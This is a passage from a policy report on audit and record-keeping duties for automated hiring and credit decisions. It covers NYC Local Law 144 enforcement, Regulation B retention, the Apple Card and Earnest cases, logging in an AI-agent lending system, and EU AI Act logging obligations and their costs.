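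Some employers had not recorded applicants' race or sex "because it's sensitive", and claimed that their tools therefore couldn't be biased. Others guessed, and auditors said that people still inferred race and sex from names, although the rules forbid it. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is. Cost is a poor explanation for these gaps, because adding two questions to an application form costs almost nothing. Privacy is a better explanation, and applicants may also decline to answer.

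Where data existed, the rules gave little guidance on which part of it to use. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows that would give "stellar results". Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, which the rules allow when there are too few records. In some cases the auditors had generated the scores at random, so those audits did not measure how the tool treated anyone.

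### Enforcement, 2023 to 2026

The city relied largely on complaints for enforcement, but a candidate who doesn't know that software rejected her has no reason to complain. In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits government agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

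According to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, and the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible cases that the city had missed. Some of the 17 may not be breaches, and one company may account for several, but the difference is too large to be explained by borderline cases.

In its review, the Comptroller's office called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In a newsletter that the blog 100percentbronx (2025) reposted, the office explained that the city had particular trouble catching employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. The city agency responsible for enforcement agreed to adopt most of the office's 13 recommendations.

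*Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since given the agency more money, staff and technical expertise. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, where he was known for aggressive enforcement. The firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use and decide in advance which records to preserve. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine stressed enforcing existing laws in a speech shortly before he spoke at an October city council hearing on AI. The council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

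There is less sign of action under Local Law 144 itself. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement when they published in 2025. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reviewed recent developments in employment law on AI, and the news it reported about the city's law was still the Comptroller's report.

### When an audit pays

In the decision rule *c* < *b* + *qF*, *c* is now the yearly cost of the audit, *b* is what the employer gains from it, *q* is the chance that the city catches and fines an employer that has no audit, and *F* is the fine plus any further legal trouble. Groves and colleagues report that the first obstacle for several auditors was clients who asked whether the audit was a good use of resources. They give no prices, so suppose an audit costs $20,000, including the staff time to collect the data.

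At the maximum rate, a single violation that lasted all year would cost $1,500 × 365 = $547,500, far more than the audit. But *q*, the chance of being caught, was tiny. The city caught about one in 18 (6%) of the possible breaches at the companies it checked. If 2,000 employers used covered tools (an assumed figure, since nobody knows the real one), the 32 it checked would be 1.6% of them. Multiplying the two percentages gives a *q* of about 0.09% and an expected fine of a little under $500.

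At that level of enforcement, avoiding the fine would justify buying an audit only if the audit cost less than $500, so halving the price to $10,000 would make no difference. The city could achieve more by checking one employer in ten each year and catching half the breaches among them. That would raise *q* to 5% and the expected fine to about $27,000, which is more than the audit costs.

*F* could also be higher. Wright and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant. But with *q* at 0.09%, *F* would have to exceed $22 million to justify a $20,000 audit.

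The benefit *b* varies. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that the law had prompted clients to manage their AI more carefully in general, and two said they earned more from advising on this than from the audits. Employers can also reduce the cost *c*, because the rules let several customers of one vendor pool their data in a shared audit. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports on HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and others, and think the reports probably drew on the same analyses. Readers of a shared audit often cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer named on the report.

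Publishing an audit can cost more than the audit itself. If a low ratio raises the chance of a $1 million discrimination case by two percentage points, publishing it costs the employer $20,000 on average. An employer that knows its ratio has already paid the auditor, so it only has to compare the risk of a lawsuit with the risk of a fine. If the expected fine is $500, an employer with a bad result will withhold it, while one with a good result can publish at almost no risk. If the expected fine is $27,000, both would publish. However, an employer that suspected a bad result before the audit would face $40,000 in total and might prefer to skip the audit.

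### Cost, scope or fear of lawsuits

In interviews reported by Wright and colleagues, several audit firms described clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. These clients are the best evidence that fear of lawsuits matters. The price of the audit can't explain their decision, because they had already paid it and posting a PDF costs almost nothing. The researchers suggest that lawyers may consider breaking the city's law less risky than publishing evidence that could be used in a discrimination case. One employer in the study had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer didn't reply when asked about it.

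The evidence that organisations publish results selectively is mixed. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, although auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. But in a later and larger collection, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. An audit with a dozen ratios can easily include a low one by chance, but many organisations were evidently willing to publish it.

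If price were the main obstacle, notices should be much more common than audits, because a notice takes only a few paragraphs and no auditor. The students found fewer notices than audits. This isn't conclusive, because employers can send notices privately, and an employer that posted a notice without an audit would reveal its own violation. But the largest companies could easily afford a $20,000 audit, and hardly any of them had published one.

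Employers' freedom to decide that the law doesn't apply explains more of their silence than cost or fear of lawsuits does. Of the 26 employers, 23 gave as their reason that the law didn't apply, and auditors heard the same from prospective clients. One interviewee in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024), which draws on the same interviews as Groves and colleagues, called the definition a huge loophole because a company can always point to "a human that ultimately clicks something".

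But this freedom lets employers avoid the audit without explaining why. A company that dislikes the expense, or fears what an audit might show, can give the software's score slightly less weight than the interview and tell nobody. Many exemptions may be genuine, but outsiders can't check because employers don't have to publish how they use the score. Gerchick and colleagues want future laws to make employers send their audits to the regulator, which would post them all in one place. Employers that claim an exemption could also be required to file a page stating which tool they use and how much weight they give it. The page would take perhaps an hour to write, and the city could use it to decide which employers to check.

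## Record-keeping in automated credit decisions

Credit is a good test of whether a record-keeping duty can last. For decades, American lenders have had to notify applicants they reject and keep their files, even as statistical scores took over much of the work of loan officers. A job seeker in New York City, by contrast, may never learn that software rejected her.

### What a lender must keep

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the 1970s to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and later added race, religion, age and other characteristics. The detailed duties are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*, a lender must keep a consumer's application, the information it used to evaluate it, the decision and the stated reasons for 25 months after telling the applicant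 the outcome. The period is 12 months for most business loans and can be as short as 60 days for firms with revenue above $1 million. A lender that learns it is under investigation must keep the records until the case ends.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.12*, keeps record-keeping costs low. It allows a lender that makes a credit decision by computer, using only the items entered from an application, to keep those items and discard the rest of the application. The lender also does not need to store a copy of the refusal letter if its system can promptly regenerate the contents.

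Neither the rule nor these comments mentions the version of the model. An investigator could see what the lender knew about the applicant and what reasons it gave her, but the text doesn't expressly require the lender to keep the model it used to make the decision.

### Reasons for a refusal

A lender has 30 days to decide on a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* requires the reasons to describe the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". It sets no fixed number of reasons but suggests that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying more.

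For scoring systems, the commentary accepts two methods of choosing the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for everyone who applied. In this invented example, the pass mark is 80 points and the applicant has 50:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
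|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Repayment history | 25 | 40 | 45 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 10 | 12 |

She falls furthest short on repayment history (15 points) when compared with people who just passed, but on income (25 points) when compared with all applicants. Both answers are acceptable, so an auditor who wants to check the letter needs the points, the averages and the method as well as her application. A more complex model has no fixed points for each factor, so the lender has to estimate each factor's contribution, for instance with SHAP values, and the auditor needs the model itself to repeat the estimate.

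The source of each item also matters, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires lenders to disclose when they relied on outside information. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that an applicant whose rental history counted against her has different rights depending on how the lender obtained that history.

### Which rules still stand

Bank supervisors also expected banks to document their models. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It called for banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people independent of the developers check them, and document each model well enough for a newcomer to understand how it worked and what its assumptions and limits were.

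Much of the guidance on automated lending has since gone, but the core duties of Regulation B remain.

| Rule or guidance | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regulation B: keep the file | In force |
| Regulation B: give specific reasons | In force |
| Regulation B: test for unequal effects | Removed on 21 July 2026 |
| CFPB circulars on algorithms and refusal reasons (2022 and 2023) | Withdrawn on 12 May 2025 |
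| SR 11-7 (2011) | Replaced on 17 April 2026 |
| OCC guidance on examining credit-scoring models (1997) | Rescinded on 17 April 2026 |

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars. The 2023 circular had warned lenders that use AI not to pick reasons from a sample form unless those reasons were accurate. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the CFPB didn't dispute the content of the guidance it withdrew. Cooley's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents in Shift From Nonbinding Policymaking* reports that the bureau now wants to issue guidance only when doing so reduces compliance burdens. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, but the guidance explaining that duty has been withdrawn.

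OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaces SR 11-7, still describes good testing, validation and controls, but states that ignoring the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on SR 11-7.

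Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes the end of the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could break the law if it hurt one group more than another. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two civic groups sued in October over the change. Lenders must keep the same files as before, but federal examiners have one fewer standard to audit them against. Some state laws still include such a test.

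### Apple Card

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him a limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He blamed sex discrimination by an algorithm, and a customer service agent hadn't been able to explain the difference. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits within days.

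The New York State Department of Financial Services, the state's bank supervisor, investigated the complaints. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) draws on interviews, several thousand pages of documents, and data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants from the card's launch that August until the complaints. The department used regression analysis to estimate whether women did worse than men with similar finances. It found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results, and it found no policy of treating them differently.

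The department also asked about the people who had complained to it, and in every case the bank could identify the factors behind its decision, such as credit score, debt or missed payments. Couples who shared bank accounts often had different credit histories, for example because only one spouse's name was on the mortgage.

These records cleared the bank of a charge its staff had failed to answer. Without them, the sudden increase in the two women's credit limits would have looked like an admission that the charge was true.

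However, the department didn't publish the regression's numerical results, so readers have to trust its analysis. It also didn't explain how it knew which applicants were women. Lenders must ask applicants for mortgages on their main homes about race and sex, but they generally may not ask credit card applicants. The Federal Reserve Board proposed lifting that ban in 1999, but it remains in place. Auditors of hiring software in New York City also lacked data on race and sex, though often because employers had chosen not to collect it. The department also acknowledged that credit histories can reflect past discrimination, which a comparison of people with similar histories will not reveal.

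The department did criticise how the bank treated its customers. Federal law requires reasons for a refusal but not for a low limit, so the entrepreneur's wife had no right to an explanation. The bank also made cardholders wait six months to appeal, but dropped that rule within days of the complaints. The report links the bank's lack of preparation to "the rush to roll out Apple Card" and to pressure to launch by a particular date.

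Release pressure seems to have affected the explanations customers got, but the bank kept the underlying data. The law required it to keep much of that data, while nothing required it to have an explanation ready for a cardholder with a low limit.

### Earnest Operations

Massachusetts settled with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, for $2.5 million in July 2025 (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

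*Assurance of Discontinuance*, the settlement between Earnest and the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, alleges that the company never tested its models for unequal effects on different groups. It also alleges that until 2018 staff could overrule a model's recommendation on whether to lend and at what price, although written policy required senior approval, and that they had no set way of recording why. According to the settlement, Earnest designed a later model at least partly to reproduce earlier decisions, so unexplained human choices could have passed into the software.

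Earnest's refusal letters were also unreliable. Employees chose the reasons from a drop-down menu, but some versions of the menu left out some of the education data that the models scored. When the true reason was missing, employees picked another. Earnest later used software to generate reasons, and when the software failed to produce one, an employee had to work out why the model had refused the applicant without being able to inspect it.

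Enough records survived to support the state's case against Earnest. Investigators had internal chats in which staff discussed colleagues' biases. They also alleged that using the average default rate at an applicant's college as an input penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest had stopped using that input in 2017.

The settlement requires much more than Regulation B does.

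| Record | Regulation B | Earnest settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Data used in the decision | 25 months | Kept for each application |
| Record of the decision | 25 months | 4 years |
| Model's prediction and how staff used it | Not named | Kept for each application |
| Model's settings, training data and dates of use | Not named | Inventory at least once a year |
| Reasons for refusal | 25 months | Earnest must be able to check each one |
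| Tests for unfair lending | 25 months for certain voluntary tests | Every year, and after events such as a model update |

Earnest must also report to the state each year for three years after an initial review and supply raw data on request. With these records, an investigator could trace a refusal to a particular model, which the federal rule doesn't guarantee.

The settlement doesn't explain why the records were missing. Cost is a poor explanation for the incomplete menu of reasons, since adding one takes minutes. It is a more plausible explanation for the lack of testing, which requires skilled analysts. If testing and better records would have cost $250,000 a year (an invented figure), the $2.5 million payment equals the savings from ten years, nearly as long as Earnest had been lending. But if the company had estimated a one-in-five chance of such a case, the expected payment would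 have been only $500,000, or two years of savings.

### Why the duty has lasted

Storage costs very little compared with the value of a loan. If an application takes up five megabytes and storage costs two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping it for 25 months costs a quarter of a cent. A lender that refuses half its applicants stores two files per loan, which costs half a cent, while the lender in the earlier example earned $100 on each loan. Software and staff cost more, but a lender needs most of the same data to collect payments and build its next model. It has less use for the files of people it refused, so the law probably makes the most difference for those files.

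Regulation B's record-keeping requirement covers almost every kind of lender and every method of evaluating applicants, so a firm can't legally undercut its competitors by not keeping records. The rule on model cards for hospital software lacked this advantage because it covered only certified products. SR 11-7 lacked it too, because it was written for banks and didn't directly bind a loan company such as Earnest.

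An applicant who is refused credit knows that someone has made a decision about her, and the refusal letter gives her something to dispute. Examiners also check lenders. The examiners' manual of the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, has a chapter on the law, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*. New York State's supervisor regularly examines all the banks it charters for fair lending, while New York City's check on hiring software covered 32 companies. Applicants and examiners both raise *q* in the decision rule.

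These conditions have existed together, so the history of Regulation B can't show which matters most. The end of SR 11-7 may help separate them. Documenting a model costs a bank as much as it did before April 2026, but supervisors will no longer criticise the bank for ignoring the guidance. If large banks keep up their documentation anyway, its usefulness to them is the better explanation. If they let it lapse, they had kept it up mainly because of examiners.

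### Decisions assembled by AI agents

A lender may also use a system of AI agents, which reaches a decision in many steps instead of one. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes such a system at a US consumer-credit business. The system checks applicants' identities and recommends whether to pass them, refuse them or refer them to a person. One agent coordinates others that verify documents, retrieve credit-bureau data and look up company policy.

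At first, the system logged its calls to other programs without the applicant's case number. The logs were good enough for fixing faults, but an auditor couldn't reliably use them to find the steps that had led to a particular applicant's refusal. The engineers then added the case number to every call, which required them to alter, retest and revalidate every existing tool. After that, internal auditors could reconstruct any case from its number alone.

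The case number also makes each search cheaper. If each case produces 50 log entries, a system handling 100 cases a day accumulates 3.8 million entries in 25 months. With an index of case numbers, an auditor can retrieve only the 50 entries for the case under review. Adding the number late was the expensive part, and a firm that designs its tools around case numbers from the start avoids most of that expense.

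A complete trace still has limits. Guda and colleagues prove that an automatic check of a case's log can establish whether the system followed five rules, such as using only permitted tools and the current policy. But the proof assumes that every call is logged and that nobody can alter the log. The check also can't show that the decision was right. A list of the documents an agent retrieved doesn't show how much each one affected the decision, which matters if the lender has to name the main reasons.

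Internal auditors also found that the agents had been applying an outdated policy. The company had dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores, but nobody had yet approved the new text for the agents' use, so the agents kept requiring it. A log with the policy's version and dates makes such errors traceable, but someone still has to compare the log with the current policy.

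About one applicant in nine never entered the system because it required both a working phone number and an email address. The company considered a separate route for these applicants but rejected it as too expensive for the product. This is clear evidence that cost pressure affected the service rather than the records. An auditor who examined only the agents' case files would miss these applicants.

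The agents improved on the earlier process, in which human reviewers left unstructured notes in several systems and the company could explain only some of their decisions. Still, this is a self-reported account of one deployment, and it relies on confidential records and gives no figures for what the changes cost. It also covers only identity checks, which are one part of a lending decision.

Most of the conditions that sustained the older duty also apply to AI agents. Records cost little if engineers plan for them. Regulation B binds lenders whatever technology they use, and lenders must still give refused applicants accurate reasons. Oversight by examiners is the weak point because the new model guidance excludes agents, though regulators plan to request comments on banks' use of AI. In Europe, logging duties for high-risk AI will cover credit scoring from December 2027.

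Colorado will increase demand for these records sooner. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks there must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or a new account, and let them correct mistakes. According to *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026), the rules also cover firms that manage existing loans or collect debts. A bank whose agents log the case number can gather a customer's data with one search. Without that number, staff may have to piece the data together for each person the bank refuses.

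## The EU logging duty and the price of a minimum record

American lenders have kept files on refused applicants for decades because the law requires all of them to. The EU AI Act applies a similar duty to many more kinds of decision. It requires "high-risk" AI systems to keep logs automatically. These systems include software for hiring, credit scoring and remote face recognition, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. But the Act does not specify most of what the logs must contain, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the duty.

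### What the Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (full text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The logs must capture events that help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, and that help the provider monitor it after sale and the deployer monitor it in use.

Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* puts the minimum at six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Providers that are financial institutions keep the logs with the documents they must already hold under financial-services law, as DATUREX's *Art. 19 AI Act* shows.

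The six-month minimum is short for an audit. If a bank refuses a loan on 10 March and keeps the log entry only for the minimum period, it could already have deleted the entry when the applicant complains on 20 September. American credit law would require the bank to keep the file for 25 months. The AI Act itself requires a provider to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years. An investigator who arrives more than a year after a decision may therefore find a full description of the system but no record of what it did.

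The Act lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that searches for a face from a street camera in a police database. Those logs must show:

- when each use began and ended;
- which database the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- who checked the result.

This list lets an auditor investigate a false match, because the log holds the image and the name of the officer who approved the match. Missed matches are harder to study, since the list doesn't cover images that matched nobody. The list also omits the model version, though a provider may need to log that to meet the general duty.

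### A duty without a list

For all other high-risk systems, the provider has to decide which events are relevant. The EU expected technical standards to settle this. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are drafting them at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a reference to a finished standard, a provider that follows the standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. The draft standard for logging, prEN 18229-1, also covers transparency and human oversight.

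One criticism is that the law and the request for standards define the logging duty in terms of each other. Article 12 requires logs that make the system traceable and support monitoring after sale, and the Commission's request asks for logging specifications that do the same. Neither specifies whether to store the full input, the random seed or the staff member's name. The standard can resolve this circularity only if it names the fields to log. While it remains a draft, following it gives a provider no legal protection.

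It is sensible to leave some of a log's contents unspecified, because a log that suits a credit model would be useless for a surgical robot. But common sense is hard to rely on for deciding what else to record, especially for AI agents. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, asks what an agent's record must contain for someone to find out afterwards which step caused a decision.

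His main example is an imaginary agent with four steps. One step looks something up and gets a yes or a no at random. The last step follows that answer nine times in ten and reverses it otherwise. The outcome ranges from 0 to 1 and depends equally on these two steps, while the others have no effect. Suppose all the answers were yes, so the outcome was 1.

An investigator measures a step's influence by making a new random choice at that step and rerunning everything after it. Doing this at the useless first step also gives the lookup that follows a new random answer, so the expected outcome falls from 1 to 0.5. The outcome falls by the same amount if she starts at the lookup, so the useless step appears as important as the decisive one.

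She can avoid this by rerunning the later steps with their original random numbers, but only if the log contains them. The first step then has no effect, as it should. Even then, the lookup appears to have no effect in about one run in ten, because the last step reversed its answer and the two influences cancel out. Mahale proved this for a toy example and had no live system to test it on. Still, it shows that a few bytes of random numbers can matter more to an auditor than pages of text, which the wording of Article 12 does not suggest.

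### The postponement

The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The lawmakers explained that standards, guidance and national authorities were late, and that keeping the old date risked "a significant increase in implementation costs". A firm that built its logs before the standard existed might have had to rebuild them.

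Cost was therefore an official reason for the delay, but the figures behind it are rough. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports the Commission's estimate that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. That estimate covers all the duties for high-risk systems, including risk management and human oversight, and the briefing gives no separate figure for logging. The Commission expected its whole package of proposed amendments to save up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that would have come from ending firms' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, but the final law kept a weaker version of the duty. The Commission did no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical.

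These are savings in firms' administrative costs. They don't account for the harm to a job applicant who can't prove what the software did with her application. The savings come from delay, so firms will still have to build the logs.

The Commission had wanted the countdown to compliance to start once standards or other guidance were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible deadlines. Niestadt reports that CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, asked for fixed dates instead, and the final law sets them. Firms can now plan, but if the standard is late again, they may have to comply without it.

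Some systems will remain exempt for longer. A provider that has sold even one unit of a system before the starting date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives providers a reason to launch a hiring tool in November 2027 rather than January 2028, and to describe later updates as minor. AI developers have already argued over whether a more capable version counts as a new model, and the same dispute is likely here.

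The European Parliament and Council allow the Commission to limit the Act's requirements, including those on logs, for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. They also exempted machinery from the Act's main requirements and told the Commission to add equivalent requirements, including log retention, to the machinery rules by August 2028.

The delay has also separated the duty to explain decisions from the duty to keep logs. Mahale points out that people affected by certain high-risk decisions have had a right to an explanation since 2 August 2026. For 16 months, an applicant can ask a bank to explain the AI's role in a refusal, but the Act does not require the bank or its supplier to have kept the log that an accurate explanation would depend on.

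### Four estimates of the cost

Published estimates of what the Act costs a firm range from a few thousand euros to several hundred thousand, mainly because they measure different things.

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment put a company's compliance costs and administrative burden at no more than €10,000, according to Niestadt. In 2025 the Commission acknowledged that several of its cost estimates might be too low. Renda and colleagues (2021), whose study for the Commission supported that assessment, estimated about €29,000 for one high-risk system. Documentation and record-keeping made up about €4,400 of this, and the rest covered data quality, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness.

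The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, warned in 2021 that a small business could pay up to €400,000. Most of that was the cost of setting up a quality-management system, a set of company-wide procedures, from scratch, so the figure is a poor guide to the price of a log. A firm that already has such a system, as many medical device makers do, would pay far less.

The best evidence on logging itself comes from one German startup, which makes AI software for training and supporting industrial workers. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) followed the company, where about ten people worked in development and related roles. Its products weren't high-risk, but its managers wanted to prepare. Two developers installed Langfuse, an open-source program that records each call to a language model with its input, output, timing and cost. The work took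 about 32 person-hours over two days.

| Estimate | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | At most €10,000 | All of a company's compliance and administrative costs |
| Renda and colleagues, 2021 | About €29,000 | Five groups of duties for one system, with about €4,400 for documentation and records |
| Center for Data Innovation, 2021 | Up to €400,000 | All duties for a small firm, including a new quality-management system |
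| Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026 | 32 hours | Installing a logging program |

At an assumed $100 an hour for wages and overheads, 32 hours cost $3,200. This excludes storage, upkeep, masking of personal data and the time people spend reading the logs. The system identified the customer's organisation but not the individual user. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos count this as a remaining gap, but the Act's explicit requirement to record the names of people who check results applies only to remote biometric identification.

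Time pressure nearly stopped even this small project, although the company had chosen to do the work, the tool was free, and the developers wanted it. The developers ran into a technical problem on the first day, and the technology chief gave them only one more day because a longer delay might have made the company miss a delivery to a customer. They finished in time.

The developers wanted the logs because logs helped them investigate customers' complaints. The architecture diagrams for the company's technical documentation took only about eight hours to draw, but the developers thought their value beyond compliance was "negligible" and worried about keeping them up to date. In a workshop, the team rated logging as high-effort and high-impact, and technical documentation as high-effort and low-impact. In the decision rule, *b* differed more than *c* between the two tasks. One of the researchers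 was also the company's AI governance officer, so colleagues may have been polite about his work, but their criticism of the documentation suggests they were fairly frank.

### Storing a million requests a day

Suppose a service handles one million requests a day and logs 8 kilobytes for each, enough for a page or two of text plus the settings. That is 8 gigabytes a day, or about 1.5 terabytes over six months. If each request instead starts an AI agent task with a 500-kilobyte trace, the six-month total is about 91 terabytes.

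Amazon's standard cloud storage had a US list price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month in 2025. Its log service, CloudWatch, which lets engineers search entries and set alerts, charged 50 cents per gigabyte received and 3 cents per gigabyte stored per month. Some monitoring services for language models charge per recorded step instead. The last row of the table assumes $6 per 100,000 steps, with one step per simple request and 50 per agent task.

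| Once six months of logs have built up | Simple requests | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Data held | 1.5 TB | 91 TB |
| Plain storage, per month | $34 | $2,100 |
| Log service that charges by the gigabyte, per month | $165 | $10,300 |
| Service that charges by the step, per month (invented price) | $1,800 | $91,000 |

Plain storage for the simple service costs about as much as a restaurant meal. Most of a firm's monitoring bill is for fast search, so a firm that looks only at that bill may wrongly conclude that it can't afford to keep six months of logs. It can keep a week or two of entries in the expensive monitoring service, where engineers need them, and move the rest to plain storage for the occasional auditor.

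Agent traces are large partly because of repetition. An agent usually sends the model the whole conversation so far at every step, and a simple log stores all of it each time. If each of *n* steps adds the same amount of text *a*, the log holds

*a* + 2*a* + … + *na* = *an*(*n* + 1)/2

If each of *n* steps adds an amount *a* of text, a log that stores only the new text at each step holds *an*. A log that stores all the text so far at each step is (*n* + 1)/2 times as large, or 25.5 times for 50 steps. Storing only the new text would therefore shrink a 500-kilobyte trace to about 20 kilobytes without losing any information, and the monthly storage bill would fall from $2,100 to about $80.

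Masking personal data can cost more than storing it, because software has to read every byte. Keeping a gigabyte for six months costs about 14 cents at Amazon's price, while the next table assumes that masking it costs $1. The firm also has to control who can open the logs, record who does, delete entries on time and repair the system when it breaks. The table assumes these tasks take 20 hours of staff time a month.

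| First-year cost at full volume | Simple requests | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain storage | $400 | $25,000 |
| Masking personal data | $2,900 | $182,500 |
| Installation, 32 hours | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| Access control and upkeep | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| Total | $30,500 | $234,700 |
| Per request | $0.00008 | $0.0006 |

The staff costs and the masking price are guesses, but storage would remain a small part of the total across a wide range of values for both. Storing only the new text at each step would also cut the masking bill for agent tasks to about $7,200. The chatbot firm from the earlier examples, which earns $0.004 on each answer, would spend about 2% of its profit on the simple log.

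For a small deployer handling 1,000 requests a day, storage and masking cost almost nothing, but installation and upkeep still come to $27,200, or about 7.5 cents per request. Small firms would therefore gain more from a ready-made log with sensible settings than from cheaper storage or a shorter retention period.

Penalties under the Act are much higher than under New York City's hiring law. The maximum fine for breaking the logging duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though smaller firms face the lower of the two. If a large firm could save $30,500 a year by not logging, a yearly chance of about 0.2% that it would be fined €15 million would outweigh the saving. Actual fines may be far smaller, and no authority has yet enforced this part of the Act, so firms can't tell what *q* or *F* will be.

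### Where the chain breaks

Several companies often contribute to one decision. Suppose a bank uses a software vendor's credit tool, which sends each application to a language model run by a third company. The bank has the application and the final decision. The vendor has the instructions it sent to the model, the settings and the score. Only the model company knows which server handled the request and whether that server was working properly, the information that was missing in Anthropic's 2025 faults.

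Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep logs only if they are "under their control". If the vendor runs the software on its own servers, the bank may control almost none of the logs. The model company usually isn't the provider of the high-risk system, because it sells a general-purpose model that the vendor turned into a credit tool. Each firm can therefore keep every log the Act requires of it, and the one entry that explains the refusal can still be lost.

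The model company's record of a request may disappear quickly. OpenAI's standard policy in 2025 was to delete the inputs and outputs of business customers' requests after 30 days, and approved customers could arrange for it to store none. Many customers want this because a breach at the model company can't expose client data the company no longer holds. But if a complaint arrives in the third month, the model company's record will already be gone.

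The vendor can close most of the gap by saving each request and answer itself, along with the exact model version and request ID, but it can't save information that the model company doesn't pass on. Model companies could attach a short code to each answer identifying the server's configuration, and keep a list of what each code means. The list would contain no personal data, so they could keep it for years at almost no cost, even for customers who want no content stored.

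The bank and the vendor also need a shared case number, like the one the American lender added to its agents' logs. Without it, each may have a complete log, but they would have no reliable way to match the entries.

### The conflict with data-protection law

Data-protection law pushes firms to keep less personal data. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) lists data minimisation and storage limitation among the main principles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under these principles, a firm should collect only the personal data it needs and delete it when the need ends. The amended AI Act confirms that these rules still apply to personal data firms handle under it.

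The GDPR and the AI Act don't directly conflict, because the GDPR lets a firm keep data that another law requires it to keep, and the retention period in Article 19 of the AI Act doesn't apply where data-protection law sets a different one. But the AI Act doesn't list the fields a credit log must contain. If it did, a bank could keep those fields and delete the rest. Without a list, a bank risks a complaint about excessive retention if it stores the whole application, and a finding that its records are inadequate if it stores only the score.

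Privacy is therefore a reason to log less, but not to omit the model version, settings or time, which contain little personal information.

The EU has made auditing easier in one respect. It now lets deployers of high-risk systems, as well as providers, use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. Auditors of hiring software in New York City often lacked such data.

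### Proof without the content

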